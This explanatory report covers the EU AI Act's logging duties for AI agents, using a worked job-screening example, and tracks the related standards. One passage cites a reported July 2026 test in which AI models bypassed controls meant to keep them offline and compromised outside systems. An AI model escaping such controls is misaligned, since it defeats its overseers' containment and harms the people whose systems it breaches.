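# From legal record-keeping duties to technical logging standards for AI agents

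## Logs, agents and European product rules

A log is a record that a computer system automatically writes of what input it received, what it did with that input, and when. Programmers have kept logs for decades, mostly to find faults. The European Union has now made logging a legal duty for some AI systems. Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), calls for "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). For most systems, the article leaves open what an entry has to contain, and standards bodies are writing the technical detail. That detail is hardest to settle for AI agents, which can take on almost any office task and choose their own steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, before agents of this kind were a commercial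 product.

### How an agent works through a task

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a database. Most agents today combine a language model, which takes in text and produces text, with an ordinary program that carries out the tool calls specified in the model's output.

An agent works in a loop. A person types an instruction, and the program sends it to the model with a list of available tools. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a request to an outside program in a fixed format, with the tool's name and arguments (for a search, the search terms). The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model has already received, and runs the model again, so the next output depends on that result. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a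 limit on steps or cost.

The model has no direct access to the mailbox or the database, so every action on the outside world passes through a program that can log it. Nobody fixes the sequence of steps beforehand, and the same instruction can lead to different searches on different days because the web has changed or the model's output varies from run to run. Anyone who wants to know what the agent did on a given day therefore needs a record from that day.

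The stakes are also higher with agents than with a chatbot that only answers questions. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that agents differ from earlier generative AI because they act, directly affecting the systems they connect to. They propose ten principles for managing the risk, and two of these, traceable identity and auditability, relate directly to logs.

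### An example: 400 job applications

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a post and hands them to a general-purpose agent, meaning an agent that its maker offers for open-ended tasks and not for one defined use. The agent reads each application, searches the web for more about the applicant, writes a ranking and emails interview invitations to the people at the top. Suppose also that this takes about 30 recorded steps per application, or some 12,000 in all. The case and its figures are illustrative; a real run could take far fewer steps or far more. Part of the log for one applicant might look like this:

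| Entry | Time | Kind of event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,111 | 10:42:07 | Tool call | Open application no. 138 |
| 4,112 | 10:42:08 | Result | CV and cover letter, three pages |
| 4,113 | 10:42:15 | Model output | Summary of the applicant's experience; plan to check the last job |
| 4,114 | 10:42:16 | Tool call | Web search for the applicant's name and last employer |
| 4,115 | 10:42:17 | Result | Ten links |
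| 4,116 | 10:42:21 | Tool call | Open the second link |
| 4,117 | 10:42:51 | Result | None: the page did not load within 30 seconds |
| … | | | |
| 4,140 | 10:45:30 | Model output | Score of 61 out of 100 |

Each row is an entry that records one event. An event is a change of state or circumstances that a log can record, or an expected change that fails to occur. In entry 4,117, for example, the page failed to load, and the applicant may have lost points because a web server was slow. If the program logged only successful steps, a reader would see a search, a gap of half a minute and then a score.

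A trace is the set of linked entries that belong to one task, in order, across every model, tool and agent that took part. While the agent works through the applications, the same servers may be running hundreds of tasks for other customers, and the raw log mixes the entries from all these tasks in order of time. The search engine and the mail server keep separate logs. A trace of the screening job would bring together its roughly 12,000 entries from these logs and leave out other customers' entries. The employer could use it to work back from the score of 61 to the page that never loaded.

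Logs and traces are meant to support traceability. Someone who was not there should be able to reconstruct how the system was functioning in enough detail to verify that it stayed within its approved version and intended purpose.

Article 12's heading, "Record-keeping", makes it easy to confuse logs with the technical documentation that the Act also requires. The company behind a high-risk system has to prepare this documentation before the system goes on sale, explaining what the system is for, how the company designed and tested it, and how people can oversee it. Employees write the documentation, which describes the system in general, whereas software writes the log during use, and each entry concerns a particular moment. The screening agent's documentation could state that the agent can search the web, but only the log could show that, for application no. 212, the agent opened the profile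 of a different person with the same name. Because the log doesn't explain what the agent was supposed to do, an inspector has to read both records to judge whether a step was out of bounds.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law for the public, says AI needs rules partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in a hiring decision. Logs can show which pages the agent read before it produced a low score, and whether it read the same kinds of pages for everyone. They do not show how the model turned those pages into a 61.

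### Provider, deployer and high-risk system

The AI Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the Act, defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. In the example, the software company that sells the agent is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Even if the software company licenses the language model from a third firm, it is still the provider of the agent because the agent carries its name. The 400 applicants, whom most of the log is about, are neither providers nor deployers.

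The Act applies its full set of product requirements, including logging, to high-risk systems. This legal classification depends on what a system is for, so capability alone does not make a model high-risk. A system can qualify in two ways. First, it can be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. In either case, that law must also require an outside body to assess the product. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Second, a system can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses including exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, typically by their faces).

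Point 4(a) of Annex III, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated matching and ranking tool as one example. The Commission has also assessed a system that recommends candidates to employers and vacancies to jobseekers. It concludes that the system does not qualify for the Act's exceptions for minor tasks, because the recommendations directly affect who gets put forward.

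Having a manager approve the agent's ranking will probably not spare an employer the high-risk classification. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Employment Spotlight*, reads the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 to mean that human involvement does not change the classification by itself. It counts only as evidence that the system's task is narrow and procedural, or preparatory, or that the system merely improves work a person has already finished. Ranking 400 people is hard to describe in any of those ways. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

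The example raises a harder problem because classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. That definition does not include the employer's instruction to the agent. The provider of a general-purpose agent may never have mentioned hiring, so such agents fit awkwardly under a law about products with a stated use.

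### From legal requirement to market surveillance

The AI Act follows the same approach as the European rules on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The legislator sets a requirement in general terms, here the ability to log, and European standards bodies then specify it technically in a harmonised standard, at the Commission's request. Using the standard is voluntary, but once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal, a system built to it benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Before the system goes on sale, it has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal requirements. The provider carries out this assessment itself or, for some systems, hands it to an independent organisation known as a notified body. The provider then applies the CE marking to declare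 that the system conforms. Once systems are in use, national market surveillance authorities can investigate them, require corrections and have them withdrawn from the market.

### When the rules apply

As of December 2026 the logging duty does not yet bind anyone. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its parts take effect in stages. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. Then the EU amended the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates:

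| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many papers on the Act still give August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems, partly because the amendment came so late. It is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, dates the amendment's adoption to 29 May 2026. That cannot be right, because the Official Journal dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

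The amendment's preamble gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards and other guidance were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament recounts that the standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready, so a provider could have to meet the logging duty in December 2027 with no harmonised standard on logging to follow.

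For some products, the logging duty may come from another law or be reduced. The amendment removes machinery from the part of Annex I where the Act's requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, including ones that reflect the Act's articles on logs, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. For the other products in that part of the annex, the Commission can limit individual requirements, including logging, where a sectoral law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. These changes do not affect recruitment, which comes under Annex III.

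A transitional rule has a large effect on recruitment. Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, this date test applies to the first unit of a given type and model. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a screening agent in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that agent in 2028 and later without meeting the logging requirement, as long as the design stays the same. How much this exempts in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model, sometimes several times a year, and regulators probably won't treat every replacement as insignificant. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design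 has changed.

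## Who must keep logs, and when a general-purpose agent is covered

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to write logs. The companies that sell and use these systems must also keep the logs, use them for monitoring and give authorities access to them. A general-purpose agent can move in or out of the high-risk class depending on how its provider describes it and what its user does with it.

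### Logging as a feature of the product

Article 12 concerns design. A high-risk system "shall technically allow for" automatic recording, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A screening agent with built-in logging would satisfy that wording even if the customer could switch the logging off. Article 12 doesn't mention such a switch, but a regulator would probably object to it, because the later duties to keep logs make sense only if logging is on. The phrase "over the lifetime of the system" is also imprecise. It most likely means that the system must be able to log for as long as it is in use. It can hardly mean that every entry must be kept that long, because the Act sets a separate six-month minimum for keeping logs.

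The log has to give a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and Article 12 names three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, its continuing check on how the system performs after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

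"Risk" here means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights under Article 79(1). The screening agent would present one if it began to mark down applicants whose CVs show a gap for parental leave. A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A new language model under the same product name could be such a change. If the log leaves out the model version, nobody can tell from it which model scored each applicant.

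Providers and deployers need different things from a log. A deployer, such as an employer checking one odd score, wants to see the pages the agent opened. A provider looking for a slow drift across hundreds of customers gets more use from error rates and counts. Article 12 requires the log to serve both, but doesn't specify how much detail that takes. Under Article 8, providers must meet the requirements in light of the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. As software for tracing agents improves, a log that was good enough for a product launched in 2027 may not be detailed enough for one launched in 2030.

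The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, not for recruitment. These logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This list suits a system that only compares faces or other features with a database. If the screening agent logged start and end times, an inspector could learn from them that the run took most of a day, but nothing about application no. 138.

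Article 13 requires the instructions for use of a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how deployers can properly collect, store and interpret the logs. This is important for agents because an employer who opens a file of 12,000 entries will struggle to interpret it without an explanation of the fields.

### Who keeps the logs

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
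| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging that serves the three purposes |
| 13 | Provider | Explain in the instructions how to collect, store and interpret logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs that are under its control |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs that are under its control |

Article 19, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Articles 21 and 26 contain the same limit. The Act does not define "control", a term whose meaning matters a lot for agents.

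If the software company runs the screening agent on its own servers, it holds nearly all the logs, and the employer may see only a page of results. The employer's duty to keep logs then covers very little, unless the contract lets the employer export the rest. The mail server, though, probably belongs to the employer. The search engine keeps its own records, and so does the firm that licenses the language model to the software company. A full trace of the screening run could be split among these four companies, but Articles 19 and 26 bind only the software company and the employer.

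Article 25(4) narrows this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of the system's tools, services and components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Tools and components released under free and open-source licences are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. A search company may not agree to such terms for one customer.

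The limit also gives providers an awkward incentive to hold fewer logs, since they would then have fewer to keep and hand over. A provider could design its agent so that entries go straight to the customer without reaching its own servers. That may be good for privacy, but an authority would then have no logs to obtain from the provider under Article 21. It would have to turn to the employer, who has a general duty under Article 26 to cooperate with authorities. The provider still has a reason to collect some data, though not necessarily full logs, because it needs data for its own monitoring under Article 72.

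### From an odd result to an investigation

Suppose the employer's HR manager notices that the agent has recommended no one over 55. Article 26(5) already requires the employer to monitor the agent according to its instructions for use. If the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk in the sense of Article 79, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the agent.

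The case may also be a serious incident. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so age discrimination can qualify even though nobody was physically hurt. If so, the employer must inform the provider immediately. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident to the authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and some large-scale incidents.

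The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authority. An agent whose model updates automatically could breach that rule without anyone deciding to. The log matters most then, because the version that scored the applicants may no longer be running.

The authority can then use its powers under Article 79, which include ordering a recall. Who made the model determines which authority is responsible. The preamble to the July amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider or corporate group developed both. Exceptions apply, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor. The AI Office also supervises deployers inside that group, while all other deployers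 remain under national supervision. If an AI company sold a screening agent built on its own model, the AI Office would request the provider's part of the log, and a national authority would request the employer's. In the running example, the model comes from an unrelated firm, so national authorities would supervise both the provider and the employer.

Under Article 99 of the Act, a company that fails to build in logging or keep the logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is the same for providers and deployers. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower amount. The Act's higher ceiling of €35 million or 7% applies only to the practices it bans. A company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%, which could apply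 to a provider that hands over a doctored log.

### What an agent for everything is intended for

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider of a general-purpose agent may describe only as handling any office task. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider's materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This holds in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do, as ranking job applicants is for any competent agent.

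The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that the presumption may be hard to rebut. The firm notes that many providers of general-purpose AI mention HR and recruitment in their marketing.

A good argument for the Commission's reading is that, without it, a provider could sell an agent that does everything, not mention hiring, and avoid the product rules altogether. The Act's definition of intended purpose takes promotional materials into account, and "any office task", taken literally, includes ranking applicants.

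But the definition refers to a use that the provider *specifies*, including its context and conditions, and a provider that doesn't mention a use hasn't specified it. The draft also distinguishes intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose, yet it treats reasonable foreseeability as a sign that a use is intended. Article 25 expressly mentions general-purpose systems that have not been classified as high-risk, so the legislator expected some of them to start outside that class. The Commission could reply that those are the systems whose providers properly excluded high-risk uses. That reading is possible, but it makes the Act considerably wider than the plain wording of the definition does, and the Court of Justice may not accept it.

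The text may also change. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation on the draft was open until 23 July 2026. The Act's deadline for the guidelines was 2 February 2026, but no adopted version appears to have come out by early December.

A general-purpose agent's hiring tasks are not labelled as such in advance. If the rule survives, a provider that accepts the high-risk label would have to either detect sensitive tasks reliably or log every task, even drafting an invitation, at a level suited to recruitment. Many providers will presumably prefer to exclude the high-risk uses.

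### The exemptions for minor tasks

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still escape the class under Article 6(3) if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains four alternative conditions, which the July amendment left as they were. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

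- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The four exceptions do not apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work or reliability. Such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

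The European Commission gives examples of exempt and high-risk recruitment software. Software that sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt, as is software that schedules interviews or checks a bar membership number against the official register. A tool that scores applicants' answers is high-risk, as is one that searches social media and job sites for candidates and draws up a shortlist, or one that runs background checks using online information and returns a risk score. The background-check tool cannot be exempt because it involves profiling.

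The screening agent does several of these things within one task: it sorts applicants, searches the web for each one's name, scores them, and sends invitations. It uses the search results to evaluate each person, which looks very much like profiling.

Under the draft guidelines, the provider could not avoid high-risk classification by splitting the work among several small agents, such as one to summarise CVs, one to search and one to rank. Where several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission assesses them as a single system. This expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The scope of the rule is less clear. One paragraph leaves the exemptions open to procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision, which presumably covers a scheduling agent. A later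 paragraph denies the exemptions to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without that qualification, and cross-refers to a paragraph on another subject. Taken literally, it would make the scheduling agent high-risk merely because it works alongside other agents. The qualified version fits the purpose of the exemptions better, and the Commission ought to state in the final guidelines which one applies.

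A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database, but it doesn't have to build in logging. This is reasonable for conventional software, because a program that only schedules interviews can do nothing else. A general-purpose agent sold as a scheduler, however, may be able to read the CVs attached to its calendar entries and comment on them. A log would be the natural way to check that it never did so, but the exemption removes the duty to provide one. Authorities can still re-examine the classification under Article 80 and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, but they may have no record of what the agent did.

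### A provider that forbids hiring

Many providers will respond by banning high-risk uses in their terms of service, but under the draft guidelines a ban alone is not enough. If the terms rule out recruitment but the website has a "screen your applicants in minutes" video, the system is still high-risk. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent in every document, from the sales material to the technical documentation. A provider that wants to be safe would presumably also train or configure the agent to decline high-risk tasks, though the draft doesn't require this.

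Suppose the provider has done all of this properly and the employer uses the agent to rank the 400 applicants anyway. The agent was not high-risk when the employer bought it. Under Article 25(1), a company takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third case explicitly includes general-purpose systems. On this reading, the employer becomes the provider of a recruitment system. It must then write the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment, register the system and make sure it can log, as well as keeping the logs.

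Typing an instruction may not modify an agent's intended purpose, because the Act defines that purpose by the provider's own materials, and an employer who ignores those materials does not change them. One could equally call the employer's conduct misuse, which would leave the agent outside the high-risk class. Neither company would then have a logging duty under the Act, and nobody would have had to record the automated ranking of 400 people. That result is hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 25, so authorities are likely to treat the instruction as a modification, at least when the employer sets up a standing process rather than a one-off experiment. The separate guidelines that the Commission is preparing on Article 25 would be a good place to answer this question.

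The wider reading has its own practical problem, because it would make the employer responsible to the authorities for logging in a product that it did not build and may be unable to change. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to help a new one with information and technical access, but this provider is exempt because it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Unless the agent already comes with good logs, the employer cannot comply, and its only lawful option is to stop using the agent for hiring.

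### An agent on the user's own computer

Control over logs shifts again if the agent runs on the employer's machines. Suppose a recruiter's laptop runs the agent's tools and stores the job applications, and only the model is remote. The record of tool calls and results is then a file on the laptop. If the agent is already high-risk when sold, the provider must still design it to write that file. But the provider has no log to keep under Article 19 and, apart from whatever the agent sends back, none to show an authority under Article 21. The employer's duty under Article 26 covers almost the whole trace. Unless the employer plans for this, the only copy may be lost when the recruiter's laptop is replaced.

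Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe the same division for agents that write software. Both work at JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, so they have a commercial interest in customers keeping such records. They argue that the company that makes a model can train it to behave more safely, but does not choose the tools, credentials or approval steps in a customer's system. Their main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They point out that the isolation and the limits on tool access were part of the software around the models. For a local agent, this software runs on the user's side, and the events most worth logging happen there too.

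The employer's legal position also depends on who built the agent. If its IT department builds a screening agent from an open-source program and a licensed model, the employer is a provider even without Article 25. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company that develops a recruitment agent and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer. The open-source licence doesn't exempt the employer, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover those placed on the market or put into service as high-risk.

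A recruiter who uses a personal agent at work without telling anyone is a harder case. The use is professional, so the exclusion for personal activity does not apply. Whether the use is under the employer's authority would depend on facts such as whether the employer tolerated it, but in either case the employer cannot keep a log it does not know about.

### Agents outside the high-risk class

Article 12 does not require logging for most agents, such as those that book travel, write code or answer customers' questions. Other parts of the Act still apply to them, including the outright bans and Article 50. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national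 authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. An agent can comply with the bans and Article 50 without keeping logs, although logs could help a company respond if it is accused of breaking these rules.

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which most agents are built on. Model makers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The chapter includes commitments to monitor models after release and to track and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one commitment in that chapter, describes four responsibilities that a model maker must assign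 within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

These arrangements help manage a model, but they don't require anyone to record what a customer's agent did on a particular day. They bind the firm that makes the model, which may not be the company that sells the agent or the employer that uses it. They also target large-scale harm, so they would not normally cover an unfair score for one applicant. Following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity either. The European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards do, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

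### China, Singapore and the United States

In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The first version seeks traceability mainly through digital certificates for AI systems and labels on their output. Labels help people find out where a text or picture came from, but they would not let anyone reconstruct how an agent ranked applicants. China's binding duty comes from the Cybersecurity Law, which is older and more general. It requires network operators to log network operation and security events and to keep those logs. A company offering an agent online would come under this law, but a log of network operation need not contain the agent's tool calls.

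Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is also voluntary, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it, but it was written for agents. Organisations following it should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, keep people accountable for what the agent does, and test and monitor it before and after deployment. Under the framework, risk depends on what the agent can access and do. For the screening agent, access to 400 personal files and an outgoing mailbox would matter more than whether hiring appears in the provider's sales material. That seems a better test for a product without a fixed use.

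In US consumer-credit law, the duty arises from the lender's decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule does not require a log of steps, and even a perfect log would not satisfy it. For example, if a lender's agent opened 30 documents and gave the applicant a score of 61, listing those documents would not explain why the applicant was turned down.

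The AI Act comes closest to this in Article 86. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly harms someone, that person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant could ask the employer for one. The trace would show that the page failed to load, but not why that lowered the applicant's score.

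## How the legal duty is turned into a European standard

A harmonised standard is meant to supply the technical detail that Article 12 leaves open. Two private associations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering), write it. Their members are national standards organisations from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom. By early December 2026 there was a draft on logging, but there was no standard that a provider could rely on.

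### Two sentences on logging

The formal procedure begins when the Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, which may accept or refuse it. They accepted a first request on AI in May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, replaced it with one that follows the final law. The new request covers ten subjects, and logging is the third.

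In two sentences on logging, the Commission asks for specifications for record-keeping and requires them to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 12. For accuracy, by contrast, it explains what it means by the word and asks for ways to measure it. The request prescribes no fields or format for logs and does not mention agents, so the standards bodies must make nearly every decision about what logs contain.

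The standards for all ten subjects must include objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. Because no standard can foresee every intended purpose, they must also at least offer a range of technical options, from which the manufacturer chooses according to its system's purpose. That choice will be hard for the provider of a general-purpose agent, because the agent could be given almost any task.

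The request covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15, along with quality management and conformity assessment. It leaves out Article 26, so an employer could not use the logging standard to prove that it had met its own duty to keep logs.

### From committee draft to Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts from companies, universities, public authorities and civil society join through their national standards bodies and write the drafts. European Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law to the experts and look out for problems, but take no part in the drafting. The Commission counted seven such officials in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

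A finished draft goes to enquiry, during which the national bodies invite public comments and then vote. In a presentation to the Council of the EU, JTC 21 asked these bodies to ensure their comments reflect a national consensus. Normally, after enquiry, the committee revises the text, the national bodies hold a formal vote on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

Publication by CEN and CENELEC doesn't yet give a provider any legal benefit. The Commission first compares the standard with the Act and the request, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Commission staff tried the checklist on all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level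 of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

One of the central clauses in the logging draft of May 2026 tells the provider to determine how much traceability suits its system. A strict reviewer might still object that this regulates the company instead of the product and leaves the company too much choice. However, Article 12 itself ties traceability to the system's intended purpose, which only the provider can specify.

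If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. According to the Commission's FAQ on standards, the burden of proof then shifts to the authorities. If the software company in the running example had built its agent's log to the standard, an inspector who thought the log recorded too little would have to show why it fell short of Article 12. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after its reference appears, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference, which would limit or end the presumption.

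### What Annex ZA does

A standard may cover only part of a legal requirement, and it may contain advice that the law does not require. Annex ZA links the standard's clauses to the provisions of the Act they are meant to cover. For example, the May 2026 logging draft has a clause on events that help deployers monitor a system, which the annex could link to the matching purpose in Article 12. A provider that followed only this clause would have the presumption for that purpose but not for the rest of the article. Under the request, the annex must also list any relevant requirements that the standard covers only partly or not at all.

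The request also requires the annex to point out differences in wording between the draft and the Act, and to state that the Act's definitions prevail. For example, the Act defines an AI system as one that "may" adapt after deployment, while the draft uses "can" to follow the conventions for verbs in standards.

The draft labels Annex ZA "informative", the usual term for parts of a standard that set no requirements, though its foreword calls the annex an integral part of the document. An engineer could build the log without reading the annex, but the company's lawyer needs it to find out how far the presumption of conformity extends.

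### An international layer and a European one

Two documents on logging are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970, from a joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, covers general logging techniques, including an information model for recording events. It is not tied to any one country's law. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects logging to the AI Act and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for much of the technique. The prefix "pr" marks a draft, and "Fpr" a final draft.

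*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) traces this division of labour to the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have cooperated since 1991. The agreement is meant to keep the two from developing the same standard separately. Where experts already agree on how to approach a problem, ISO takes the lead, and CEN works alongside it or builds on the result.

European bodies do not always accept this arrangement for AI. The request allows them to use an international standard only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a basis for the Act's quality management rules because its objective and concept of risk differed too much from those of the Act, which defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness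 Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

Logging is easier to share across legal systems, because the technique for storing a tool call with its time and result can be the same in each. The European layer should specify which tool calls matter for an applicant's fundamental rights, because that is a question of European law.

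### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadlines in both requests. The first deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament. The second request, dated 23 June 2025, set a deadline of 31 August, and ten weeks was hardly realistic for a procedure that includes a public enquiry and a vote.

Logging originally shared a draft with transparency and human oversight. The Serbian standards body's record of the project, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), still has the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight". In March 2026, a separate project on transparency and human oversight began as Part 3 (ISS, 2026), and logging continued alone as Part 1. When the German standards body published the draft for comment in August, the title of Part 3 mentioned only human oversight.

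Because of the split, the logging draft did not have to wait for the other subjects, and it went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. The split also made consistency harder, because the clauses on what to record and those on what a human overseer must be able to understand are now in separate documents with separate timetables. They need to be consistent because a manager who oversees the screening agent needs to see what it did, and the log is the obvious source.

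CEN and CENELEC had already changed their procedure in October 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures intended to make key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would give final comments before the enquiry. A draft that passed the enquiry vote could then be published without a formal vote.

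### Where the standards stood in December 2026

The logging draft will not meet that target. The project record for the May 2026 text of prEN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. A newer Serbian record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists 27 July 2026 as the close of voting, but no result or revised text appears to have been published by early December.

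The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is closer to completion. National bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German project page, still lists the European version as a final draft.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
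| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft of May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | General logging techniques | Final draft, not yet published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
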